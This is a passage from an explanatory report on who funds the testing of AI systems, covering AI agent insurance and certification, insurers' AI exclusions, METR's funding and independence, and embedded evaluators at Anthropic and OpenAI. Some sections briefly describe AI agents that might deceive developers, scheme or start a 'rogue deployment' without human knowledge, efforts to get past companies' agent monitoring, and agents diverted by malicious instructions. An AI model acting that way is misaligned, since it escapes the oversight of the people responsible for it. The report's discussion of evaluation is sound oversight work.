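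The vendor, not the insurer, pays for an AIUC-1 audit, which makes the vendor eligible for insurance. The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor also chooses the auditor. Schellman became the first AIUC-1 auditor in February (Schellman, 2026), and BSI, the British standards company, also offers the audits.

A vendor that passes the audit names the three to five risks that worry it most and buys cover for them, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). AIUC designs the policies with traditional insurers. Kvist expects systems that pass to get better terms, much as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags.

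### The first policy

ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voice agents, announced the first live policy in February 2026. The policy covers financial losses from invented answers, data leaks and unauthorised advice. Before ElevenLabs got its certificate, its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The announcement doesn't give the number of failures, the premium or the most the insurers would pay.

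If the tests were spread evenly, each category had about 417. An agent that passed all 417 could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.7% on prompts of that kind, at 95% confidence. As with bounties, prompts written to cause failures don't show how often ordinary users get a wrong answer. The insurer needs to know how often that happens and what each mistake costs. The logs that auditors review might help.

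Intercom, which makes a customer service agent, has also signed up. ElevenLabs also markets the certificate to its customers and tells them that agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to certification. The rest matters because each customer gives its agent different instructions and access to different records. AIUC told the regulators that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a particular use is properly set up. Hospitals face the same problem when they rely on another hospital's test of the Epic sepsis model.

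The vendor also decides which of its agents to certify. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", and Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, model version and data the audit covered. He also tells them to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### Cover for poor performance

Munich Re, a German company that insures other insurers, has sold cover for AI performance since 2018 under the name aiSure. The policy typically backs a guarantee that an AI vendor gives its customers. Munich Re's own specialists examine the system, agree on a minimum level of performance and set a price. Munich Re pays if the system falls below that level.

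Armilla, a Canadian company, began by assessing AI models. In 2023 it started offering insurer-backed warranties on models it had assessed. In 2025 it added a liability policy from insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policy can also pay out if a system becomes much less accurate than it was at the start.

Munich Re tests AI systems to limit its own losses, so it is the clearest case of an insurer paying for validation, even if it recovers the cost through the premium. Armilla also tests systems, but other insurers carry much of the risk, as in AIUC's arrangement.

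Performance cover also requires measurement after deployment, because neither side can settle a claim without it. If a vendor guarantees that its software catches 90% of fraudulent payments, someone has to establish how many it caught and missed. This is much closer to external validation than testing with hostile prompts is, but it works only where both sides can agree on what counts as a correct result. A guarantee on a sepsis model could lead to a dispute over when sepsis begins. The results also normally stay between the vendor, its customers and the insurer.

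### Insurers that leave AI out

Many insurers, however, now want to remove cover for damage caused by AI from their ordinary liability policies. These policies may already cover such damage simply because they don't mention AI, the lawyer Alana McMullin explained in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, effective January 2026. The first removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third for injuries and damage from a company's products and finished work. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the exclusions apply to any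 machine-learning system with "the ability to create content or responses". That definition is broad enough to include most chatbots.

WR Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It excludes claims over any use of AI, and even over a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. AIG told regulators in Illinois that claims over generative AI were likely to increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers made similar requests. State regulators approved more than 80% of these requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs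 Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information.

It is still unclear how many businesses have lost cover. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's exclusions, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In August *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. By September the exclusions were on thousands of general liability policies, and brokers might not have noticed, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). In October John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

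An insurer that has excluded AI losses gains nothing from an audit, because *E*₀ is already zero. Lam defends exclusions, arguing that without them some insurers might refuse to cover a business at all. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI website, argues that insurers should promote better risk management instead.

Exclusions create customers for separate AI policies. In February 2026 S&P Global profiled Testudo, a start-up selling cover that larger insurers were dropping. In November Cowbell announced a policy for US businesses that use AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). These insurers have a reason to pay for audits, at least if they expect to sell enough policies.

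### Too few claims to learn from

To price a policy, an insurer needs to know how often systems fail and what the failures cost. Car insurers learn this from millions of claims a year. AI insurers have very few, and Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it collects data.

The shortage also makes it hard to tell whether an audit works. In the invented example, an audit cut the chance of a claim from 4% to 2.5%. An insurer would need to follow about 2,200 audited customers and 2,200 unaudited ones for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. By then many of those customers would be using different models.

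Lawsuits are a poor substitute for claims data. AI-related suits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher. But McMullin says most have been about issues such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination, which are little help in pricing the risk that a voice agent gives bad advice. AIUC wants companies to record incidents and near misses in a common format. That would produce data faster than waiting for claims, if companies were willing to share their records.

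### One fault, many claims

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 4% chance of a $2 million claim in any year. It expects 40 claims a year, and in most years it will get between 28 and 52. If it charges each company $80,000 a year, the premiums cover the claims in an average year.

Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and each year there is a 4% chance that a bad update makes them all claim at once. The average is still 40 claims a year, but in a bad year the insurer owes $2 billion, or 25 years of premiums. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that correlated losses of this kind are among insurers' main worries.

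Audits help less with a fault that many companies share than with ordinary faults. If every company passes the same test and the test misses the fault, the insurer gets no warning, even with 1,000 certificates. AIUC told the regulators that relying on a few testers or methods can produce "correlated false confidence".

Kvist proposes sharing very large losses with the government, citing the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 US law that combined private insurance for nuclear accidents with government backing for larger losses. Investors could also take on part of the risk by buying catastrophe bonds, which lose value if a disaster happens. These arrangements would let insurers stay in the market, but an insurer whose losses are capped has little reason to pay for tests for risks that could cause losses above the cap.

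### Harm that never becomes a claim

An audit saves an insurer money only if it prevents harm the insurer would have had to pay for. Suppose an audit costs $25,000 and prevents $100,000 of expected harm, but only 20% of that harm would have led to a claim. The audit would save the insurer $20,000, which is less than its price, so the insurer would not buy it, even though society would gain a net $75,000.

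The share may be very low for hiring tools and clinical software, because rejected applicants and patients rarely know enough about the software's role to sue. Other harms are spread across so many people that no single victim has enough at stake to hire a lawyer.

Koivula and Tlaie think lower premiums could push AI companies to pay for frequent assessments, but only if strong liability laws make clear who is responsible for harm. Such laws would cause a larger share of harm to result in insurance claims. They would help most where a victim can identify the system and prove the damage, for instance after an AI agent makes an unauthorised payment. A rejected job applicant would also need access to the employer's records to prove harm.

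### Who profits from the certificate?

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites the security writer Zack Korman, who argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which also took payment from the companies they rated.

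AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. According to TBPN Digest, however, traditional insurers currently hold that risk on their balance sheets, which weakens the founders' argument. AIUC still has some reason to be strict, because a run of bad claims could drive those insurers away and ruin its reputation. Large companies that buy AI agents also help to shape the standard, and they have no obvious interest in an easy test. An insurer could remove much of the conflict by hiring its own tester or, like Munich Re, using its own staff.

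Some proponents want governments to increase demand. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work at AIUC, recommend that governments approve or reject insurers' requests for exclusions, and require frontier AI companies that sell to government to carry explicit cover for AI risks. Wider compulsory cover would give insurers more premiums and claims data. It would also stop companies like the ten in the invented example from operating without insurance.

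A company required to buy insurance will look for the cheapest policy that meets the requirement, and an insurer can keep its price down by skipping the audit, setting a low payout limit or excluding the most likely losses. A law requiring insurance would therefore have to set minimum cover, and probably minimum testing, to increase validation much.

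## Donors and taxpayers fund the testing of frontier models

Much of the outside work on the risk of people losing control of advanced AI systems depends on donations and public money. Insurers have little reason to pay for tests of this risk, because such a disaster would be too large for any policy to cover.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a US non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on a computer and studies whether they might take harmful actions nobody intended. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit, and became a separate organisation in December 2023.

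### Where METR's money comes from

Donors provide most of METR's money. METR names as funders the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, along with the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Taxpayers already pay for some of its work too. METR also names the UK government's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office.

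METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from people who work at frontier AI companies. In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, its founder, Beth Barnes, was open to such gifts if they made up less than half of METR's funding and senior decision-makers were excluded. Transluce, another US non-profit evaluator, accepts them. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. If the Anthropic donors hold much of their wealth in company shares, a Transluce report that damaged Anthropic could also make them poorer.

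AI companies give METR large numbers of free tokens, the fragments of text by which they charge for using their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an evaluator who accepts tokens worth millions of dollars is not financially independent. METR's financial independence depends partly on how it uses the tokens. Tokens for testing the donor's own model are like a car that a manufacturer lends for a crash test. The car insurers' institute avoids such loans by buying its cars from dealers. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, which saves it money it would otherwise need to raise.

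Donations can overcome the free-rider problem. A donor who cared about patients everywhere might pay for a validation that no single hospital would buy, and would want the results published. Donors also decide which problems to fund. METR's mission is to prevent catastrophic mistakes with advanced AI, so gifts to METR will not pay for bias checks on hiring tools.

### A small staff

In November 2025, METR (2025) told donors that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. That amount would pay for ten researchers if each costs $500,000 a year including overheads. Barnes described hiring as the main limit on METR's output, and said fundraising limits hiring because AI companies offer researchers so much money.

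According to Gyges, METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees. Its website lists 25 technical staff and seven in operations, in addition to its leaders and policy team. Anthropic employs thousands. Gyges concludes that METR has too few people to record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it.

Even a small team can find new problems. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Three weeks is about 120 working hours, close to the 115 that Stanford needed for an audit. But a small team has to choose a few things to test.

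### METR reviews Anthropic's evidence

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as of mid-July. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low in February to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

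METR published its assessment of that rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

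Anthropic can cite METR's agreement with its risk rating only for the models METR considered. If the risk is low because a model has limited abilities, a more capable model could pose a higher risk even with the same safeguards.

The review shows that METR will publish serious criticism of a company whose cooperation it needs. However, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft but changed none of its conclusions. When a company has a veto, readers cannot tell from the published reviews alone whether it has blocked a more critical one. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and so checked the company's argument rather than testing its models.

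The terms had improved by November, when METR reviewed another part of the same report. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the findings depended on the redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, and added that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

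For a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can see METR's main conclusions but have to trust its judgment of the redacted evidence.

### Friends, former colleagues and job offers

To test for conflicts of interest, METR staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and how the person involved contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all this would "have materially less trust in the assessment". METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest.

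In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman applies the test to METR and similar groups and thinks they fail. He asks readers to imagine that the AI companies were BP and Shell, that oil investors' charities funded the evaluators, and that staff moved freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. The comparison is useful because METR's staff have to guess what an outsider would think, and people in a close-knit field may find its connections more normal than outsiders do.

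METR has acknowledged some of these connections, disclosing in a passage Gyges quotes that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

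In one case, METR investigated a 2026 incident between OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that he joined after the investigation ended. A reader applying METR's test might also want to know when he and OpenAI first discussed the seat.

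Jobs raise a similar problem. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman gives two examples from METR:

- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, where he is still on the staff list. He then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The post that Bak-Coleman cites for the move dates from September 2025, about five months before that assessment began.
- One evaluator on the November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures in METR's own report for this.

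In both cases, METR used a checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The checklist covers whether evaluators "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors. METR could truthfully answer no about the person in job talks, and Cunningham's earlier employment did not appear in the checklist. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The forum could close much of this gap by asking about recent and prospective jobs as well as current ones.

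AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that people from the companies are well suited to evaluate models. An evaluator who helped train a frontier model will probably know where to look for problems. But that justifies hiring such people more than it justifies letting them assess a former employer straight away. Brundage and colleagues, a large group that includes METR's president, Chris Painter, recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction. For an organisation of about 35 people, that could mean leaving some of its best-informed staff off an assessment.

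### Donors with stakes in AI companies

An evaluator that refuses company money may still be funded indirectly by people who have invested in AI companies. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. That programme had received money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges thinks Coefficient Giving probably expected the grant to reach METR, but admits having no proof. METR's list of supporters names neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving, although it ends with "many others".

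Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. METR reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, co-wrote. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

Two supporters that METR names have a more direct link to Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same round. They may since have sold their shares or given them to charity, and neither investment shows that anyone influenced a METR report.

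It is also unclear which way such a donor would want the results to lean. A harsh report could lower the value of an investment in Anthropic. But people generally give to METR because they worry about AI, and they might give more after an alarming report. Critics in Washington have raised this second concern, and Curi reports that they have singled out METR staff for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who fear an AI catastrophe. An evaluator funded only by worried donors may therefore need outside checks on its alarming findings as much as on its reassuring ones.

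METR depends more on the companies it assesses than on any one of these donors. It earns no fees from Anthropic, but without the company's cooperation it would lose access to unreleased models and internal records, and probably the free tokens too. Gyges's simplest objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Anthropic could still do so if METR received more donations.

### How much of the work concerns models in use?

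METR tests some models shortly before release, but it has long argued that this is not enough, because a company may already be using a powerful model internally. The US government's definition of deployment includes models that employees rely on for real work. The table counts METR's main published assessments of particular companies' models from October 2025 to early November 2026.

| Type of work | Number | Timing |
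|---|---|---|
| Tests of new models from OpenAI and Anthropic | 2 | Before release |
| Advice on OpenAI's safety experiments with its open models | 1 | Before release |
| Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | 5 | Models in use |
| Attempts to get past companies' monitoring of their own agents | 2 | Models in use |
| Assessment of agents inside four companies | 1 | Models in use |
| Assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | 1 | Models in use |

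By this count, nine of the 12 concern models already in use, at least inside a company. But five of the nine are reviews of Anthropic's own reports. One, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage in internal or public use. A review like this can expose a weak argument, but it isn't external validation in the sense of a new test on outside data.

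For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used those models. METR combined its own tests with incidents that the companies had reported privately. It concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

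METR published these results about two months after the assessment period ended, compared with 11 to 37 months for the studies of the Epic sepsis model. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR told donors that repeating such assessments looked much more promising than examining one model at release. Research grants rarely pay for repeat tests, so funding them is a good use of donations if donors keep giving and companies keep agreeing to take part.

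This work still provides little evidence of how well AI systems serve ordinary users. METR looks mainly for agents that might deceive people or escape control, so a company could do well in such an assessment while its public chatbot regularly gave poor medical advice.

### Governments pay for their own testers

The UK government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, giving it and its predecessor task force an initial £100 million. By 2025 the institute had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, which also tests face recognition. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024.

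Public money gives these institutes some advantages over METR. Their staff don't need to persuade foundations to renew a grant, and governments can share classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks with them. But both institutes started without legal power to demand access to a model. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. These agreements were voluntary, and a company that dislikes a government's findings can give it later or more limited access to the next model.

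The institutes have done much of their best-known testing of American models before release. In late 2024 they published joint pre-release tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The UK institute also briefly tried to break the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 before its launch.

CAISI has tested some models after release without needing a company's permission. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. Because anyone could download the models, CAISI did not need DeepSeek to grant access, and other researchers can repeat the tests. These were laboratory tests, however, and did not examine what had happened to DeepSeek's users.

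Politicians can also decide which models get tested. The Trump administration had directed CAISI in its AI plan to evaluate Chinese models, so the choice of DeepSeek was partly political. In June 2025, the administration had renamed the institute, removing "safety" from its title, and asked it to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That role may make it awkward for CAISI to publish bad results about the American industry.

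The UK institute also changed direction in February 2025, when the government replaced "safety" with "security" in its name and announced that the institute would not focus on bias. British taxpayers therefore pay for tests of whether a model could help with a cyberattack, but the institute is unlikely to check whether the same model treats job applicants fairly.

In September 2026 the White House still relied on a voluntary process and wanted the industry to find ways to police itself, according to Curi. One official said the leading companies needed to agree on what they wanted. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some companies have since signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent outside evaluators. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' transparency efforts were good but "only based on their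 goodwill".

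## AI companies pay their own evaluators

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, though it acknowledged in the announcement that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet.

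Accenture's staff will work inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's. They can watch models in training, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and releases them, and question its employees. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. It will try to make models misbehave, check whether they pursue aims Anthropic did not intend, and test safeguards.

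If Anthropic spreads its $1 billion evenly over five years, it will spend $200 million a year. At $500,000 per researcher, the cost assumed earlier for METR, that would pay for 400 researchers, more than ten times METR's staff. But the money is for building capacity in the field, and some of it may go to training and software, so the figure doesn't show what an audit costs.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

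Accenture also makes money by helping its clients use Anthropic's models. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Tens of thousands of Accenture developers were to get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the tool's largest deployment at the time. The companies also agreed to develop products together for banks, hospitals and governments.

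This gives Accenture a reason to be lenient even if Anthropic welcomes criticism. In an invented example, a consulting firm makes $10 million a year from evaluating an AI company and $90 million from installing that company's models for clients. A harsh report raises the chance of losing the evaluation contract by 20 percentage points, which costs the firm an average of $2 million a year. It also puts off some clients, which shrinks the installation business by 5%, or $4.5 million. The AI company could not prevent this larger loss by promising never to retaliate, because the loss comes from the firm's own clients.

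Accenture has some protection against such a loss. It announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), so it could still earn money from clients who switched to OpenAI. It is also large enough to survive without Anthropic's business. But Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts even though the $52 million Enron paid it in 2000 was less than 1% of the firm's revenue. The partners in charge of a large client usually have much more at stake than the firm as a whole.

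### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit evaluator that takes no money from AI companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on equipment Anthropic supplies. They can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do.

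METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic has given up the veto it held over METR's earlier review. Anthropic can still require redactions within categories of sensitive information that it defined in advance. It also decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories, so how much it can redact depends partly on its own interpretation.

EconoTimes adds that Anthropic has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. METR has similar access but less authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. As Gyges objects, Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

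METR's assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, published three weeks later, shows what an outsider can learn from internal documents. Anthropic had written in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private numbers that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was consistent with that figure, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

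Anthropic told METR that its heavy redactions to this assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, since details of how a company speeds up its research would help its rivals. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently if they had seen it.

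### OpenAI's four assessors

After Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made his own pledge on 12 September. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme against their developers. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Transluce is the non-profit that accepts gifts from AI company employees.

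| Arrangement | Payment | Access | Length | What the company can redact | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic pays; fee undisclosed | Comparable to an employee's | Investment planned over five years | Not settled when announced | Not settled when announced |
| METR at Anthropic | No fee, under METR's policy | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Ongoing | Sensitive information in preset categories | Its findings, with no veto |
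| Apollo at OpenAI | No fee announced | Selected models, training data, records and staff | Four months | Confidential information, including evidence | Two reports |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | No fee announced | The insides of models in training | No term announced | Under OpenAI's general protocol | Lessons as the work goes on |
| METR at OpenAI | No fee, under METR's policy | Versions and records of a model from one large training run | Two assessments planned | Under OpenAI's general protocol | Under OpenAI's general protocol |
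| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Six weeks | Intellectual property and other non-public information | A report on released models only |

Transluce has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation. They can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

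Apollo has some protection against unfair redactions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how each redaction affects its conclusions, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Information from conversations with employees is harder to publish because Apollo needs formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent evidence.

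Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a month. If Apollo can confirm this in the logs, it can report it. If Apollo cannot see the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from a mistaken or resentful employee, but it also lets the company keep a true claim out of the report.

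Goodfire's work is less like an audit, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the help. He also argues that the programme as a whole falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Transluce says its own access does not reach that level.

### Conditions that evaluators have set

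The AI Evaluator Forum, the group of research organisations whose conflict-of-interest checklist METR used, published an open letter on the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal. More than 100 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Joy Buolamwini of Gender Shades and staff of METR and Transluce. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

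1. Evaluators are independent of the company. It does not own or govern them, they have no other significant business with it, and their pay does not depend on what they find.
2. The company embeds several organisations with expertise in different risks, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms. The company can redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as privacy and security.
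4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering results, and their funding is secure even if they produce some.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's senior risk assessors, except to customers' sensitive data.

Accenture fails the first condition because of its Claude business. Its fee alone would not be a problem, since the forum objects only to payment that depends on the findings. Some signatories work for organisations that compete with Accenture for this role and may benefit from a rule against other business, but other industries have adopted similar rules for auditors.

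OpenAI meets part of the second condition by choosing four organisations. But their first assessments all concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so none of them is checking, for instance, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic has a wider range of evaluators because it also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group.

The redaction terms do not meet the third condition. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any "non-public information", a much broader category than critical interests. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is even broader, because it applies even if the results contain nothing sensitive.

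Unpaid evaluators have no fee to lose, but that does not fully satisfy the fourth condition. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with deeper access, and OpenAI has agreed to this only as an intention. If an evaluator embarrasses the company in the first round, the company could postpone the second. METR's work at Anthropic seems to come closest to meeting the fifth condition.

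### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for how much confidence an audit can justify. Access is a large part of it, along with time and how far the auditor has to take the company's word:

- **Level 1** is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The auditor sees some non-public information but relies heavily on what the company provides. The better outside tests of recent years fall here.
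- **Level 2** also covers how the company is run. The auditor sees more internal information and depends less on the company's own statements.
- **Level 3** requires deeper and longer access, so that the auditor can check most important claims directly.
- **Level 4** is continuous verification that should hold up even against a company trying to deceive the auditor. Governments could rely on it in an international agreement.

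Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Transluce's six weeks with a handful of models look like level 1. METR's access at Anthropic could support a level 2 audit if METR has enough people to use it. Six people cannot monitor a company with thousands of employees closely enough for level 4, however much access they have.

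### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September 2026 that listed four commitments but no dates. In December they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

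The companies hire the auditors, so they will presumably pay them. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet its deadline by signing a contract on December 31. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI describes its four assessments as fulfilling the accord, so a short pilot may be enough.

An auditor also needs something to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Good results on a test may only mean that the model learned in training how to pass it. An accountant can check a company's cash against its books, but an auditor hired under the accord might first have to work out what would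 serve as the books.

### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on models already in use. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, the code expects developers to bring in independent evaluators before release, and in practice the developer usually has to pay them. The code makes exceptions if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or if the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

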